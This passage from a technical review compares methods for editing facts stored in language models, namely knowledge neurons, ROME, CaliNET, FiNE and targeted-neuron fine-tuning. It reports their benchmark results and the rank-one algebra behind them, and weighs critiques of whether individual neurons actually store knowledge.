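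| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, presumably on facts it didn't know well. Editing knowledge neurons raised this share by only 6.5 percentage points and lowered specificity by 5.2 points. It also made the model's writing more repetitive, with the fluency score falling from 626.6 to 570.4, compared with 621.9 for ROME.

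The method compared poorly with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with a limit on each change made the new answer more likely than the old one 99.1% of the time, and its specificity was only 2.6 points below that of knowledge neurons.

The method might have done better if its settings had been adjusted for GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues used the default settings of an independent reimplementation by the research group EleutherAI, whereas for fine-tuning they first searched for the best layer and the best limit. Dai and colleagues had worked on BERT and adjusted their search separately for each relation. The 28.7% is therefore a fair measure of how the method performs on GPT-2 XL with default settings, but perhaps not of what it could achieve there.

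Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, tested the method on two larger models, T5-XL with 3 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the top prediction. On CounterFact, the success rate was 47.86% for T5-XL and 1.66% for GPT-J. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it was 22.51% for T5-XL and 11.34% for GPT-J.

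The T5-XL result on CounterFact is better than the 34.4% that Dai and colleagues reported for BERT and the 33.57% that Yao and colleagues got from fine-tuning one layer. Success on rephrased prompts was nearly as high, at 46.78%, which suggests that successful edits tend to survive rewording. On CounterFact with GPT-J, the edits almost never produced the new answer, yet they changed about 42% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts.

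Yao and colleagues do not make it entirely clear which edit produced these numbers. In their appendix, they describe adding scaled embeddings to the value slots, but then describe the edit as doubling the neurons' activations, which would strengthen the old answer. If the code doubled the activations, the low scores are little evidence of how well the update from the 2022 version works. They also used EleutherAI's default settings.

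Dai also helped develop an alternative, CaliNET (2022), with Qingxiu Dong, Sui and others. It adds new neurons to the FFN and trains them on the corrected facts, leaving the existing value slots unchanged. This avoids having to find the old fact, but CaliNET's success rates in the tests by Yao and colleagues were only 5.17% to 43.58%.

### How ROME changed the edit

ROME also changes the second layer of an FFN, and a little algebra shows how closely the two edits are related. Let the columns of a matrix *W* be the value slots of one block, so that the layer turns a list of activations *m* into the output *Wm*. Dai and colleagues add the same vector, *d* = −λ₁*e*(old) + λ₂*e*(new), to each chosen slot. If *s* is a list with a 1 for every chosen neuron and a 0 for every other, the edit is

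$$\hat W = W + d\,s^{\top},\qquad \hat W m = Wm + (s\cdot m)\,d$$

A change of this form, one column vector times one row vector, is called a rank-one update. The list *s* acts as a key because the summed activations of the chosen neurons determine how much of *d* the layer adds on each prompt. If a fact's knowledge neurons lie in several blocks, each block gets its own rank-one update.

ROME keeps this form but calculates both vectors differently:

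$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,q^{\top},\qquad q=C^{-1}k_*,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{q\cdot k_*}$$

Here *k*\* is the pattern of activations across the whole layer when the model processes the end of the subject's name, averaged over several random lead-ins. The matrix *C* records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on 100,000 samples from Wikipedia. The vector *v*\* is the layer's target output for this subject. ROME optimises *v*\* to make the model give the new answer while changing the model's general description of the subject as little as possible.

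The matrix *C* matters because some neurons are active on almost all text. Suppose neuron A always has an activation of 1, while neuron B has an activation of 1 on the 1% of text that mentions Ireland and 0 elsewhere. An edit that gives both neurons a weight of 1 affects other text half as strongly as text about Ireland. ROME's formula gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 100, so the edit doesn't affect other text. Dai and colleagues can achieve this only by leaving A out, which their search and filter are meant to do.

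ROME also subtracts *Wk*\*, the layer's existing output for the subject, so the edited layer outputs exactly *v*\* when its input is *k*\*. Dai and colleagues' rule has no such term. ROME also accounts for how later layers affect an edit, because it tests each candidate for *v*\* by running it through them.

The two methods also edit different places. To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average over 1,000 facts. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time, and restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. ROME therefore edits a middle layer at the point where the model processes "Ireland", whereas most knowledge neurons in BERT lie near the top, and Dai and colleagues found them at the gap, where the model predicts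 the answer.

Because ROME's key depends on the subject, the edit can affect other facts about that subject. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that after ROME changed the American actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic. Across three models, other facts about the edited subject stayed the same in only 37% to 49% of tests. CounterFact doesn't detect this problem because its specificity prompts are about other subjects.

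ROME also edits only one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues presented it as a research tool. It already performed poorly when Pan and colleagues used it to make 100 edits to GPT-J, and its scores approached zero with more edits.

### Back to individual neurons

Pan and colleagues responded by returning to single neurons. Their method, FiNE, scores neuron *i* for a word *t* by multiplying its activation by the match between its value slot and the word's output embedding *u*ₜ:

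$$c_{i,t}=m_i\,(v_i\cdot u_t)$$

This measures how much the neuron directly raises the word's score, as in the toy calculation for "Oslo" and "Dublin". Computing it requires no gradients, but it leaves out the neuron's indirect effects through later layers. FiNE scores neurons separately for every word piece of the old answer, so it can handle longer names. It selects about 20 neurons per fact and excludes the last few layers, where edits tend to make the model repeat itself.

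FiNE then learns a separate vector to add to each chosen slot. Training rewards the new answer and penalises both repetition and changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt. Because each slot gets its own vector, the edit is no longer rank one. It changes fewer than 100,000 weights, compared with at least 45 million for ROME.

The draft of *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) submitted for peer review applies FiNE's learned edit to the neurons found by the method of Dai and colleagues. This useful test is missing from the main results of the final version. Both versions apply the edit to randomly chosen neurons.

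| Success rate for new answers | GPT-J | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5% | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| Knowledge neurons, original edit | 18.1% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Knowledge neurons, FiNE's edit | 66.6% | 84.6% | 61.9% |
| Random neurons, FiNE's edit | 85.6% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| FiNE's neurons, FiNE's edit | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The original edit did worse than no edit. The scores without an edit are surprisingly high for false answers, perhaps because the scoring gives credit for parts of longer answers. Editing the same neurons with learned vectors worked far better, so much of the method's weakness on these models comes from adding fixed embeddings rather than from its choice of neurons.

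But random neurons did even better. The comparison may not be quite fair, because the two sets may differ in size and the random neurons probably also avoided the last layers. Even so, the result is awkward for a method whose main idea is to find the right neurons. The original edit's poor results may share a cause with the earlier poor results, since Pan and colleagues ran their tests in EasyEdit, the toolkit Yao and colleagues had released.

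Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, combined neuron selection with fine-tuning. They added noise to the whole prompt, restored one neuron at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. In two small versions of GPT-2, about 1% of neurons contributed heavily to a given fact. In the smallest version that is around 370 neurons, compared with about four per fact in BERT. The counts depend on the cutoff each team chose, but the larger one makes it harder to think of a fact as having a handful of dedicated neurons.

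The overlap within relations was also very large. The most common of these neurons appeared in 99.4% of facts with the same relation in the smallest GPT-2, and in 94.8% in the next larger model. To keep an edit from altering those other facts, Zhou and colleagues added training prompts about other subjects with the same relation and penalised any change in the model's answers. They updated only the weights of the selected neurons.

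On 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, this method produced the new answer 98.5% of the time and on 87.2% of paraphrases, with a specificity of 79.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning had a specificity of only 30.7%, though the extra prompts probably account for some of the difference. ROME scored higher on all three measures, at 99.6%, 95.1% and 80.5%.

### Does a working edit show where a fact is stored?

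The results for FiNE lend some support to Paul's argument on the Alignment Forum that such an edit should work on any active neuron. They show that editing random neurons works well for inserting a new fact if the additions to those neurons are learned through training. A successful edit shows that changing the chosen neurons can make the model give a new answer, but the old answer may have come from elsewhere in the model.

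The choice of neurons still matters for how well an edit generalises. When Pan and colleagues replaced the subject's name with an alias, editing the neurons FiNE selected produced the new answer about 90% of the time on all three models, compared with 61% to 79% for random neurons. The selected neurons also promote relevant words. For an actress's Indian citizenship, the top neuron in GPT-J promoted "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". This is evidence that the neuron is related to India and could be shared by many facts, but not that it stores this person's citizenship.

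In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar, using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT they found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". The search found the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Both neurons were in the upper blocks, where the search also finds neurons for facts.

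Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of other plural words, including "two" and "several", which had not been used in the search. It even lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

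Silencing the number neurons rarely changed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word. In the most affected test, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues took this, together with the 1.66% to 47.86% success rates from Yao and colleagues, as evidence against the idea that the neurons store information. But they only silenced the neurons and did not try the value-slot edit on grammar, and the doubts about settings described above apply to Yao and colleagues' figures. A model could also store the same information in several places, so removing one copy would change few answers.

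Their tests of ROME are more persuasive about what an edit fails to do. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The toothache example is harder to excuse, because someone who had changed their mind about toothache would give the same advice for tooth pain. Whether the edited association counts as "knowledge" depends partly on definition, but it is clearly narrower than a human belief.

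The most direct challenge to the neurons themselves is Peter Balogh's *Darkness Visible*, which examined the last block of GPT-2 Small. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh took the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores. Eight neurons appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the prompts covered unrelated facts. Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh concluded that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that the facts arrive from elsewhere through attention.

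The rise is strange, because silencing any one neuron with a high positive score should make the right answer less likely. Perhaps the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons behave differently when 20 of them are silenced together. Either way, the test differs from the original procedure, which compared several phrasings of each fact and kept only about four neurons.

Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, and the figures from the 2022 version suggest it may not be. In BERT, facts of different relations share almost no knowledge neurons, and silencing a fact's neurons makes the right answer less likely.
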